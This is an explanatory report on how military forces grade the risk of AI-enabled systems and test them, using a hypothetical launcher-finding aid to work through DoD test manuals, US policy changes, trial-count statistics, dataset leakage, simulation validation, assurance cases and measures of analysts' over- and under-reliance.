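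It would be better to lower the aid's risk grade only after a test shows that analysts catch its errors. The aid would start with the grade it would have if its marks went directly to a weapon. Testers would then hide deliberately wrong marks among its ordinary ones and count how many the analysts caught under a realistic workload. If the analysts caught nearly all of them, the grade could be lowered, but only for that use, at that workload, and with analysts who had the same training.

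A programme could also improve the check before measuring it. It could have the analyst record her own view of an image before the mark appears, so that she cannot copy the mark. It could also give her a radar image of the same spot, which may not share the photograph's faults.

Testing how well people catch a model's errors makes the human check look better than it is. People who know they are being tested tend to look harder than they would four months into a quiet deployment, and crude planted errors are easier to catch than the model's real ones. A force should therefore give the check less credit than the test result suggests and measure again in service. This effort is worthwhile only where an error could do serious harm, so a spare-parts forecast would not need it.

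### How American testers set the scope of a test

The Department of Defense requires two assessments before testers plan an operational test of an AI-enabled system, and neither produces a grade on a fixed scale.

The risk-based level of test assessment determines how much independent testing a decision needs and how much data testers can use from earlier tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) lists nine example factors, including the system's complexity, the quality of its requirements, the adequacy of the contractor's tests and how closely the test environment reflects operations. Only one of the nine, sensitivity to failure or compromise, directly concerns the consequences of an error.

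The assessment therefore mostly measures how far testers can trust the evidence they already have. For example, two targeting aids may be equally dangerous, but the one whose contractor tested it in realistic conditions with soldiers present will need less independent testing. This is a sensible way to save money, but it does not make the well-tested aid low-risk, and the force still needs to judge the potential harm separately.

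The team adds to that judgement with a mission-based risk assessment, in which it considers the unit that will have the system, the climate and terrain, and what an enemy could do, including attacks on the AI itself. For the launcher-finding aid, it would consider decoys, netting, jamming of the image link and tampering with the training data.

The manual's example process uses system-theoretic process analysis, a method that traces accidents to failures of control among people and machines. The team starts from a loss, such as a strike on civilians, and maps who controls what. It then looks for instructions that would be dangerous if given wrongly, too late or not at all. This can reveal combinations of problems that a matrix misses. For example, a slow link and a hurried analyst may each be tolerable, but together they can send aircraft to a place the launcher left an hour ago.

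Without a scale, the team that makes both assessments can use its judgement, but it can also be pressured to favour a modest test programme, which is cheaper and faster. The programme manager charters that team. Someone outside the team must approve the test strategy before operational testing can begin, but for systems the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does not oversee, that person is the milestone decision authority. An independent check on the grade is most valuable in those programmes because the Director does not provide one.

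### High-impact uses and the June 2026 memorandum

Governments can also specify in advance which uses need extra care. The Biden administration did this in an October 2024 framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25. The framework prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing their risks, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* by EPIC, an American privacy group that criticised the framework's removal.

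The framework was stricter about human review than the safety standard is. A use could count as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, even when a person made the decision.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the phrase almost certainly covers it, because the Biden administration had written the framework to go with NSM-25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the decision on the grounds that NSM-25 was outdated and burdened the adoption of AI with ideological mandates.

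EPIC objects, correctly, that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable, but it does not list which uses require more testing than others, leaving that to later policy. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue new rules for governing AI in national security systems. It is not clear whether they have done so.

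A high-impact category could return in those rules. Under the memorandum, officials must stay as close as appropriate to M-25-21, the guidance for civilian uses of AI, which has such a category. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Some of those methods may be classified, which would make it hard for outsiders to see how the government matches tests to risk.

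Military test requirements remain in force even though the framework is gone. The two test manuals are based on the department's own directives and on Instruction 5000.98, so they apply until the department changes them. But national-security agencies no longer have a common list of the uses that deserve the most care.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers ethical and legal risks as well as safety, and makes senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI. A British team therefore has to consider harms that an accident matrix leaves out, such as a model working less well on one group of people than on another.

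### When a tool drifts into graver uses

A risk grade can go out of date without any change to the software. Suppose analysts have used the launcher-finding aid to sort images for six months, and it has worked well. Then, during an offensive, the strike cell asks them to send every mark with a score above 0.9 directly to its screens. The use has moved from low risk to high, but there is no software update to prompt a new test.

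The Department of Defense's AI manual requires a plan to monitor for changes to the design or the environment that may call for more testing. The strike cell's request changes neither, so a programme could follow the plan and still miss the request. The Army made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it took an automatic mode from nuclear missile defence and used it in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

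American policy now makes such moves more likely. The White House memorandum tells agencies to share AI technologies, where possible, across the national security enterprise for multiple missions. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, NDTV reports. It also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. An aid that moved from advising an analyst to starting an engagement under her supervision would go from index 3 to index 1 in the safety standard's matrix.

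Regrading a system takes time that a commander whose base is under drone attack may not have. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed this problem in a memo on counter-drone systems that he signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a system's safety review for a given use unless a material change has added to the risk. Officials are to issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he later issued a corrected copy of the memo.

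The rule against repeat reviews is reasonable if officials define the use case narrowly. A gun that passed its review for a desert outpost should not need another for a neighbouring outpost, but it should need one before it defends an airport, because friendly aircraft will fly past it all day. An official who described both uses as "base defence" could skip the second review.

Urgency is a good reason for a commander to accept a high risk, but it should not lower the grade. A gun that shoots down a friendly helicopter does the same damage however urgently the base needed the gun. If the record shows the high grade and that someone knowingly accepted the risk, the next commander will know to look for a safer arrangement when the emergency ends.

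Programmes can also make drift harder by writing the approved use on the grade, logging who receives the output, and treating a new recipient or a new kind of decision as a material change. For the launcher-finding aid, engineers could block the connection to the strike cell's screens until an official outside the unit had approved a new grade.

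## How much test evidence each risk grade needs

To turn a risk grade into a test plan, a team needs to know the highest error rate the force will tolerate and how many trials would show that the system stays below that rate. The Department of Defense gives neither figure in its AI test manual, so each programme has to work out both.

Testers can set the tolerable error rate from the expected deployment. If a strike cell expects the launcher-finding aid to examine 2,000 vehicles during a campaign, and the commander will accept at most two errors, the tolerable error rate is 0.1 per cent.

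### From an error rate to a number of trials

The easiest test to calculate is one that the system must pass without a single failure. If the system fails in a share p of trials, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers want enough trials that a system as bad as p would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

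The table rounds the results up. The error rate given for each grade is illustrative. The last column shows how many trials testers need if they allow one failure.

| Risk grade | Error rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Medium | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| High | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answer as the formula. In each case testers can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below the figure in the second column. That means a system with a higher error rate would have passed the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. The chance that the system is good enough also depends on what testers knew beforehand, so it may not be 95 per cent.

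Good systems often fail a zero-failure test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the medium-risk limit, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. Even a system with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would fail about one test in four. Testers may therefore prefer a longer test that allows a few failures, but they have to fix the length and the number of allowed failures in advance, because they can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence if they keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable.

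Testers also have to count only launchers as trials when they measure how often the aid misses one. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent therefore takes 299 launchers, however many other vehicles the photographs contain. If one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, testers would have to check about 60,000 vehicles in ordinary surveillance photographs to find 299.

### How war breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that test conditions match those in which the force will use the system, and that the error rate stays the same, but none of these assumptions is safe in war.

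Photographs from one flight share the same light and terrain, and often show the same vehicles. Suppose testers have 300 photographs, 30 from each of ten flights, and errors within a flight have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of photographs by 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 44 independent photographs. If the system makes no errors, testers can rule out error rates above about 7 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent they could if all 300 photographs were independent. Taking ten photographs from each of 30 flights would give the equivalent of about 107 independent photographs.

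A test can also contain the right conditions in the wrong proportions. If the aid errs on 0.5 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 8 per cent in haze, a test with one hazy photograph in ten will show an error rate of 1.25 per cent. A unit that spends half its time in haze will see an error rate of 4.25 per cent. Testers can correct for this by weighting the error rate in each condition by how often the unit expects to meet that condition, provided they recorded the conditions and tested enough in each.

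Enemy adaptation is harder to allow for. After losing a few launchers, an enemy will look for ways to hide the rest, so the conditions that make the aid fail will become more common. No prewar sample can include a decoy that nobody has built yet. Testers can have a team play the enemy and try to fool the aid. This can reveal weaknesses, but the team's success rate does not estimate how often a real enemy will succeed.

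### Why accuracy misleads when targets are rare

Suppose the launcher-finding aid examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are launchers. It finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other vehicles. That gives about 47 correct marks and 199 false ones, so only about one mark in five is right.

The aid's accuracy, the share of all vehicles it classifies correctly, is nevertheless 98 per cent. A program that never marked any vehicle as a launcher would score 99.5 per cent, because 9,950 of the 10,000 vehicles are not launchers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with the example of a model that would be almost perfectly accurate but useless because it always predicts no terrorist attack.

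Precision, the share of marks that are right, is more informative, but it changes with the share of launchers even if the aid itself stays the same:

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct marks | False marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 50 | about 47 | 199 | 19% |

Developers often include many targets in their test sets because recall can't be measured well with only a few. A contractor who tested the aid on equal numbers of launchers and lorries could truthfully report 98 per cent precision, but four marks in five would be wrong in use, where one vehicle in 200 is a launcher. To reach 95 per cent precision there, the aid could wrongly mark only about 0.025 per cent of the other vehicles, one-eightieth of its present rate. Testers should therefore report recall and the false-mark rate separately, then calculate precision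 for the share of targets the unit expects.

Combined scores can hide the problem again. The common F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and weights them equally. The aid's F1 score is about 0.32. A different aid that found only 19 per cent of the launchers but was right in 95 per cent of its marks would get the same score. The second aid would leave about 40 launchers free to fire, whereas the first would overwhelm the strike cell with lorries marked as launchers.

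The choice of measure also affects what the contractor builds. In the guidebook's hypothetical example, a contractor is rewarded for a chemical-agent detector that catches every attack, so it trains the detector to avoid misses. False alarms may then become so frequent that troops cannot use the detector. Testers should ask commanders how many false marks they would accept to find one more launcher, and check that the developer trained the model with a similar trade-off.

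### The four kinds of dataset

A trial counts as evidence only if the developer did not use it to build the model. The Department of Defense's AI manual therefore separates four kinds of data:

| Dataset | What it is for | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers check the learning and adjust the settings that control it | Developers, with access for testers |
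| Test | Developers and testers assess the model once it has finished learning | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers estimate how the model will perform in operations | Testers, who withhold it from developers |

The independent test dataset must not share any items with the other three datasets. It must be representative of operations, draw on existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning, and account for faulty inputs. It should contain some examples similar to the training data and some from new conditions, and testers should add to it over time.

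The programme manager and the test agencies appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The manual defines this role only loosely, so the test agency would be wise to keep the independent files itself rather than leave them with the programme.

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the people or software building the model. This can happen when someone copies a file into the wrong folder or, less obviously, through near-duplicates. Two frames of the same launcher taken a second apart are different items, so one could be in the training data and the other in the independent test without breaking the rule against shared items. Splitting the data by flight or place prevents this better than splitting it by image.

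A large gap between scores is a warning sign. If the aid finds 97 per cent of launchers in the shared test set but 82 per cent in the independent one, the developer may have tuned the model to the shared set, for example by choosing whichever of 20 versions scored best on it, or the independent set may be harder. To help tell which, testers can compare scores on similar photographs from both sets, such as clear desert scenes. If the gap remains, leakage or overfitting (learning the peculiarities of the available examples) becomes more likely.

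Leakage into the independent set itself has the opposite effect. It closes the gap and makes a bad model look good. Testers have to check for it directly by comparing flight numbers, places and times and by searching for nearly identical images. They also have to send developers the photographs on which the model failed, so that developers can fix the fault, and then replace those photographs with new ones before the next test.

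The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns that if the test set is very unlike the training data, the model may fail without testers learning much, while a test set that is too similar doesn't show how the model handles new conditions. Researchers have proposed ways to measure this similarity. There are few measures of how well the data match the operating environment, so the guidebook says testers should expect to rely on expert judgement at first.

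### Covering the operating conditions

Even thousands of trials can miss a weakness if most repeat the same situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations for an autonomous system. Testers have to choose a few situations that reveal as much as possible.

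In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once, using a plan that lets them separate the effect of each. They use combinatorial testing to find failures that occur when particular conditions are combined. A common version tests every pair of conditions at least once.

The launcher-finding aid might face three kinds of terrain, three kinds of light, three ways of hiding a launcher and three camera angles. Trying every combination would take 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 test conditions, but nine are enough to cover every pair:

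| Test | Terrain | Light | Launcher | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Clear | In the open | Overhead |
| 2 | Desert | Haze | Under netting | Slanting |
| 3 | Desert | Dusk | Among lorries | Low |
| 4 | Forest | Clear | Under netting | Low |
| 5 | Forest | Haze | Among lorries | Overhead |
| 6 | Forest | Dusk | In the open | Slanting |
| 7 | Snow | Clear | Among lorries | Slanting |
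| 8 | Snow | Haze | In the open | Low |
| 9 | Snow | Dusk | Under netting | Overhead |

Each setting appears three times, so testers can also compare, for example, the three snow tests with the three desert tests. This comparison is fair only if the effect of one condition does not depend much on the others. If snow matters only at dusk, nine tests are too few to reveal that reliably.

The grid also leaves out most combinations of three conditions. Testers try the aid on netting in desert haze and in a clear forest, but not in a hazy forest, where an enemy might well hide a launcher. Testers should add the combinations that intelligence officers consider likely or that an enemy would choose.

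With a fixed number of trials, testing more conditions leaves fewer trials for each. If testers spread 299 launchers evenly over the nine tests, each gets about 33. If the system misses none, the result supports a miss rate below 1 per cent for that even mixture of conditions, but only below about 9 per cent for any single condition. Supporting 1 per cent in every condition would take nine times 299, or 2,691 launchers. A programme with a high-grade use may have to use 299 launchers in each of the conditions where an error would be worst and accept weaker evidence elsewhere.

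Machine learning makes the gaps between test points more dangerous. An aircraft usually behaves smoothly between two tested speeds, and engineers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense notes in its AI guidebook that most machine-learning models have no comparable theory, and that a small change in input can greatly alter the output. Test points may therefore have to be closer together and cover a wider range than in the usual experimental designs. Testers can save some effort by working in rounds. If the aid does badly in test 4, the next round can vary the thickness of the netting and the angle of the sun to find where performance starts to drop.

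The plan also has to allow for conditions that testers cannot control, such as haze. They can wait for haze, search archives for it or simulate it.

### Simulation and its validation

Some failures are too rare or dangerous to stage. A test team cannot fly a helicopter with a broken transponder past an armed gun in automatic mode, but it can simulate the encounter thousands of times. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated too, so testers can often run it faster than real time. Live tests can include elements of both, such as a real crew tracking a mix of real and simulated aircraft.

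Testers then have to validate the simulation by comparing its predictions with live results. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. It also recommends using government-owned simulations, so that they are independent of the developer's goals.

For the launcher-finding aid, testers could photograph 200 real scenes and recreate each one in the simulator. If the aid found the launcher in 168 of the photographs but 192 of the simulated images, the simulator would be making the task too easy. Running a million more simulated scenes would reduce the random error in the estimate of simulated performance, but it would not close the gap between simulated and real performance.

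A simulated image can look convincing to a person and still mislead a model, which may rely on a faint texture that people ignore and the simulator's designers left out. Engineers can also miss failures if they simulate the sensor's timing inaccurately or run the model on a different computer from the one the unit will use. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) advise in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that simulating a machine-learning model may not be practical, though they see promise in using simulated data to develop future models. Testers should run the real model inside the simulated world where possible.

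Validation also does not extend far beyond the live data. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook cautions that the available methods cannot validate a simulation for conditions without live tests if the system may behave very unevenly there. Testers often want a simulation for those same conditions. Simulations may be most useful for finding failures, which testers can then try to reproduce safely in live tests. Even an imperfect simulator can reveal failures worth investigating, but a long run without failures is reassuring only to the extent that the simulator has been validated.

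### Reusing earlier evidence

Testers need fewer new trials if they can count old ones. The Department of Defense's AI manual tells test agencies to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. Testers can simply add the contractor's 2,000 trials to the test agency's 995, for a total of 2,995, only if both sets of trials used the same version of the system, similar conditions and the same definition of failure.

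Retraining usually breaks the first requirement. According to the manual, training involves chance, so even the same data can produce different models. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can also change its behaviour. After either change, testers can easily run the new version on recorded images and compare the results image by image. This matters because two versions may both find 98 per cent of launchers but miss entirely different ones, which the overall score would not show. The plan for monitoring and updating the system should set how much live testing to repeat.

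Testers can also give old trials partial weight, for example by counting 2,000 trials of an earlier version as 500. No formula gives the right discount, so testers should justify it by the differences between the versions. They should also set it before seeing the new results, or they will be tempted to choose whichever figure lets the system pass.

### Assurance cases

A force can combine test results, simulations and old data in an assurance case, which is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about the system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the overall claim for every military AI system should be that it will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims and decide in advance what evidence each one needs and who will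 review it. They then test, fix the problems they find and test again until the relevant people accept the case. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the force has to set its own.

For the strike cell, a claim might be that fewer than one fuel lorry in 10,000 ends up on the target list by mistake. A direct test would need 29,956 lorries without an error. The assurance case could instead rest on three smaller claims:

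- The aid marks fewer than 5 per cent of lorries as launchers.
- Analysts accept fewer than 20 per cent of those wrong marks.
- A radar check confirms fewer than 1 per cent of the wrong marks that analysts accept.

Multiplying the three limits gives 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With no failures, the claims need 59, 14 and 299 trials, a total of 372. (The second claim also needs a realistic test with operators.)

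Most of this saving disappears because the radar has to be tested on lorries that both the aid and an analyst have already mistaken for launchers, since these may also be the ones that look most like launchers on radar. If the aid marks 2 per cent of lorries as launchers and analysts accept 20 per cent of those marks, only one lorry in 250 passes both checks, and testers would need about 75,000 lorries to collect 299. They could test the radar on ordinary lorries instead, but only by assuming that the checks fail independently. They could also build lookalikes, but would then have to argue that these resemble the lorries that would be mistaken for launchers in war.

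Confidence that every claim holds also falls as the number of claims grows. If testers have 95 per cent confidence in each of three limits, their confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85 per cent. They can compensate by testing each limit more strictly.

An assurance case is valuable because it makes such assumptions visible, but the people who write it usually want the system accepted and may collect only favourable evidence. Someone with no stake in the programme should review it and look for ways the claim could be false. For the strike cell, a good reviewer would ask at once whether anyone had tested the radar on the right lorries.

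### Whether testing can ever show a very low failure rate

Software safety researchers have long argued that testing alone cannot show a system to be extremely reliable. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Showing that a ship's automatic gun attacks friendly aircraft less than once per 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours of testing without such an attack. Ten guns running day and night would need nearly three and a half years, and by then both the software and the threat would probably have changed.

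People also tend to overestimate how well a clean record predicts future performance. An assessor who initially treated every error rate as equally likely, and then saw 299 trials without an error, should put the chance that the next 299 will also be error-free at only about 50%.

Some trials take little time. Engineers can run a model on 30,000 recorded photographs overnight, which is enough to test the launcher-finding aid for an error rate of one in 10,000 if the photographs are independent and someone has established what each one shows. This does not help much with the gun, because its errors depend on a whole encounter between ships, aircraft and crew.

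Another reply is that the force only needs the system to do better than the people or equipment it would replace. A gun that errs once in 2,000 engagements may be clearly better than a crew that errs once in 500. The comparison is fair, but the force must then also measure the crew's error rate, which can be just as hard if the errors are rare. Jordan and Sparrow consider requirements problematic when they compare AI with people on human-like tasks.

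Engineers can also use formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has certain properties, for part of the system. The Department of Defense considers these methods stronger than testing where they apply. They are difficult to apply to a trained model because nobody wrote its rules. Engineers can more easily place a simple, conventional program between the model and the weapon. For example, it could stop the gun from firing into a corridor reserved for friendly helicopters, whatever the model's output. Engineers could then examine this program in depth and require less of the model.

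With a safeguard like this, an enemy missile could use the corridor, and testers have to check that the block works in time, that it does not interfere with the rest of the gun, and that friendly pilots stay inside the corridor. It still seems the best of the replies for high-grade weapons because it reduces how much the force has to prove about the least predictable component.

None of the replies refutes the original argument. If a force requires a failure rate of one in a million and its tests support one in a thousand, the remaining factor of a thousand depends on the safeguard, the simulation and the assumption that separate checks fail independently. The official who approves fielding should see the measured rate listed separately from those assumptions.

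## How to define and measure calibrated reliance

Trials of the launcher-finding aid measure how often it errs. Analysts affect how many of those errors reach the strike cell, so testers also have to measure how analysts respond to right and wrong advice. Testers then need a standard for how often analysts should have followed the advice.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Advice can be right or wrong, and an operator can follow or reject it:

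| | Operator follows it | Operator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct decision |

Testers turn the two kinds of error into rates:

Over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice

If testers divided accepted errors by all advice, rather than by wrong advice alone, a better machine would make its operators look more careful. Suppose an analyst accepts every mark the aid makes. If 20 marks in 200 are wrong, her errors come to 10 per cent of all marks. If engineers improve the aid so that only four are wrong, the figure falls to 2 per cent, although she still checks nothing. Her over-reliance rate, the share of wrong marks she accepts, is 100 per cent in both cases.

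The aid also gives advice when it leaves an object unmarked. An analyst who passes over an unmarked launcher has followed wrong advice and made an omission error. Testers should calculate separate rates for marked and unmarked objects, because a crew that examines every mark closely may never look at the rest of the image.

### How likely is likely enough

An operator seldom knows whether a piece of advice is right, but she can roughly estimate the probability p that it is. Let W be the loss from accepting wrong advice and R the loss from rejecting right advice, both measured relative to the correct decision.

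If she accepts the advice, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p)W. If she rejects it, her expected cost is pR. Accepting is better when

(1 − p)W < pR, or p > W/(W + R)

If the strike cell's commander considers striking a lorry ten times as bad as leaving a launcher alone, W is 10 and R is 1, and an analyst should accept a mark only if it is more than 91 per cent likely to be right. If a base uses the same marks to warn its troops, accepting a wrong mark sends people to the shelters for ten minutes, while rejecting a correct one leaves them in the open. With W at 1 and R at 10, the base should act on any mark that is more than 9 per cent likely to be right.

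The chance in the formula applies to a single mark, given everything the analyst can see. She may know that the aid is right nine times in ten and still reject a mark because she can make out the lorry's cab.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. Commanders have to choose that ratio, because testers have no special knowledge of how bad it is to hit a lorry. Commanders who disagree about the ratio can check how much it changes the threshold. A ratio of 5 to 1 gives a threshold of 83 per cent, and 20 to 1 gives 95 per cent.

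Operators can often check a mark before accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a second sensor always gives the right answer and using it carries a penalty of 0.2 on the same scale as W and R. With W at 10 and R at 1, the analyst should accept a mark without checking only if the probability that it is correct is above 98 per cent, reject it without checking only if that probability is below 20 per cent, and use the sensor in between. A low penalty for checking therefore makes the exact threshold between accepting and rejecting much less important.

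### Why accuracy picks the wrong crew

Testers give two crews the same 200 hard images. The aid has marked one object in each image as a launcher, and 180 of the marks are right. The harm from each kind of error is the same as for the strike cell.

| | Aid alone | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks accepted, out of 20 | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Right marks rejected, out of 180 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
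| Over-reliance rate | 100% | 60% | 25% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 90% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Total cost | 200 | 129 | 68 |

A force that judged by accuracy would prefer crew A to crew B, and might remove the analysts because the aid is more accurate without them. Ranking the aid alone and the two crews by the consequences of their errors reverses the order. Accuracy counts a strike on a lorry and a missed launcher as one error each, so it doesn't show that crew B prevented 15 wrong strikes but gave up strikes on 18 launchers to do so.

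If the base used the same decisions to warn its troops, the total harm from errors would be 20 for the aid alone, 102 for crew A and 185 for crew B. Crew B's caution would then be a serious fault. The right level of reliance therefore depends on the mission risk, so testers cannot set a target for the crews until someone has decided how harmful each kind of error is.

Testers may not need to know exactly how much worse one error is than the other. Crew B does better than crew A whenever accepting a wrong mark is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one, and few people would dispute that it is for a strike. The small number of wrong marks is a bigger problem. With only 20, crew B's result is compatible with a true over-reliance rate anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent. To measure that rate precisely, testers need enough wrong marks, because adding right ones doesn't narrow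 the range.

People can also reach the same accuracy while following a system's advice at very different rates. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates the possible range for yes-or-no decisions. If the system's advice and the person's final decisions are each right 70 per cent of the time, the person may have followed anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the advice.

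Their equations are useful to a tester whose contractor has reported only percentages. The share of all cases in which the operator followed right advice is

(final accuracy + share of advice followed + system accuracy − 100%) / 2

Crew A followed 183 of the 200 marks, or 91.5 per cent, which gives (89.5 + 91.5 + 90 − 100) / 2 = 85.5 per cent, or 171 images. Subtraction gives the other three outcomes.

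### Why the target is seldom zero

Ideally, both rates would be zero. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance that requires this, since people must agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. But an analyst who accepts a mark with a 98 per cent chance of being right has made a good decision even if the mark is wrong.

Suppose half of the 200 images are clear and half are hazy, and the aid is right on 98 of the clear ones and 82 of the hazy ones. An analyst can see the haze but has no other way to tell right marks from wrong ones. At a threshold of 91 per cent, she should accept every clear mark and reject every hazy one. She then accepts two wrong marks and rejects 82 right ones, at a cost of 102. Her reliance is perfectly calibrated to what she knows, but her under-reliance rate is 46 per cent and her accuracy is 58 per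 cent.

Crew B's cost of 68 suggests that its analysts can see more than haze. An analyst who saw nothing to distinguish the marks would have to treat them all alike. She should then reject all 200, at a cost of 180, because accepting them all would cost 200.

Testers should therefore compare a crew's result with the best result achievable with the same information. This is the approach of Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They object that the common definition mixes up forming a correct belief about how likely the AI is to be right with making the best decision about whether to follow it, given the information at hand. They add that it gives a choice between two nearly equal options the same weight as a choice in which one option was clearly better.

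The weakness of this approach is that someone has to estimate how useful the information was, which is easy for haze but hard for the shape of a shadow. Testers need only the correct answers to calculate the two error rates, so they can report those rates first and use the comparison to interpret them.

### Advice that matches the operator's own answer

An analyst who thinks she sees a launcher, and then learns that the aid has marked it, will usually report a launcher. She would probably have reported it without the aid, so her report is not evidence that she relied on the aid. Testers can identify such cases by asking for her answer before she sees the mark and again afterwards.

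Suppose testers do this with crew A, and find that its analysts never reject a mark that matches their first answer:

| | First answer agreed with the mark | First answer differed, then accepted | First answer differed, then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 right marks | 150 | 21 | 9 |
| 20 wrong marks | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Crew A accepted 12 wrong marks, but the aid changed an analyst's mind in only four of those cases. In the other eight, the analyst had already mistaken the lorry for a launcher. Teaching the crew to be more sceptical of the aid might prevent the first four errors. Preventing the other eight, which account for 80 of the crew's total penalty of 129, probably requires giving the analysts better images or more practice in telling launchers from lorries.

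Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out all cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. They define two measures for the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person moved to the right answer, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the advice was right. For crew A it is 21/30, or 70 per cent.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she kept her right answer, out of those in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong. For crew A it is 8/12, or 67 per cent.

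These measures isolate the aid's influence, but a force also needs to know about the eight shared mistakes, because the strike cell would receive those marks too. Testers should count the cases of agreement separately and keep them in the over-reliance rate.

Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. If analysts in service will see the marks from the start, testers can have a similar group judge the same images without the aid. This shows roughly how often people would have agreed with the aid on their own, but not what any one analyst would have thought.

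### Comparing the published measures

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three main approaches. Ten experiments compared the person's final decision with the AI's advice, ten used an approach like that of Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the technology dominated the person's judgement, for better or worse.

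The three approaches can give the same behaviour different names. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an analyst who starts with the wrong answer and switches to the aid's correct one shows "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the approach. The dominance approach also reports odds ratios instead of proportions, so readers cannot compare its results directly with those of the other two.

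The table applies several measures to crew A, whose first answers differed from the aid's marks in 42 cases. The formulas for agreement and switching come from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

| Measure | Calculation for crew A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction: final decisions that match the advice | 183/200 | 92% |
| Switch fraction: changes to the advice after an initial disagreement | 25/42 | 60% |
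| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 29/42 | 69% |
| Over-reliance rate, out of all wrong advice | 12/20 | 60% |
| Over-reliance, out of wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer | 4/12 | 33% |
| Over-reliance as Raees and Papangelis define it, out of all initial disagreements | 4/42 | 10% |

A contractor could therefore report the same crew's over-reliance as 60, 33 or 10 per cent without falsifying any data. Contracts and test plans should specify the denominator, and reports should give the counts. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, gives the denominator for each rate. It reports that people missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities for help, and that the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases in which they were right at first.

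The agreement and switch fractions measure how much people follow advice, but not whether they should have. The same is true of the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as measuring how far people move towards advice on a continuous scale. If an analyst estimates that a launcher is 40 kilometres away, the aid's estimate is 60 and she settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 kilometres, a weight of 0.75. She has relied on the aid too much if the launcher is 42 kilometres away and too little if it is 60.

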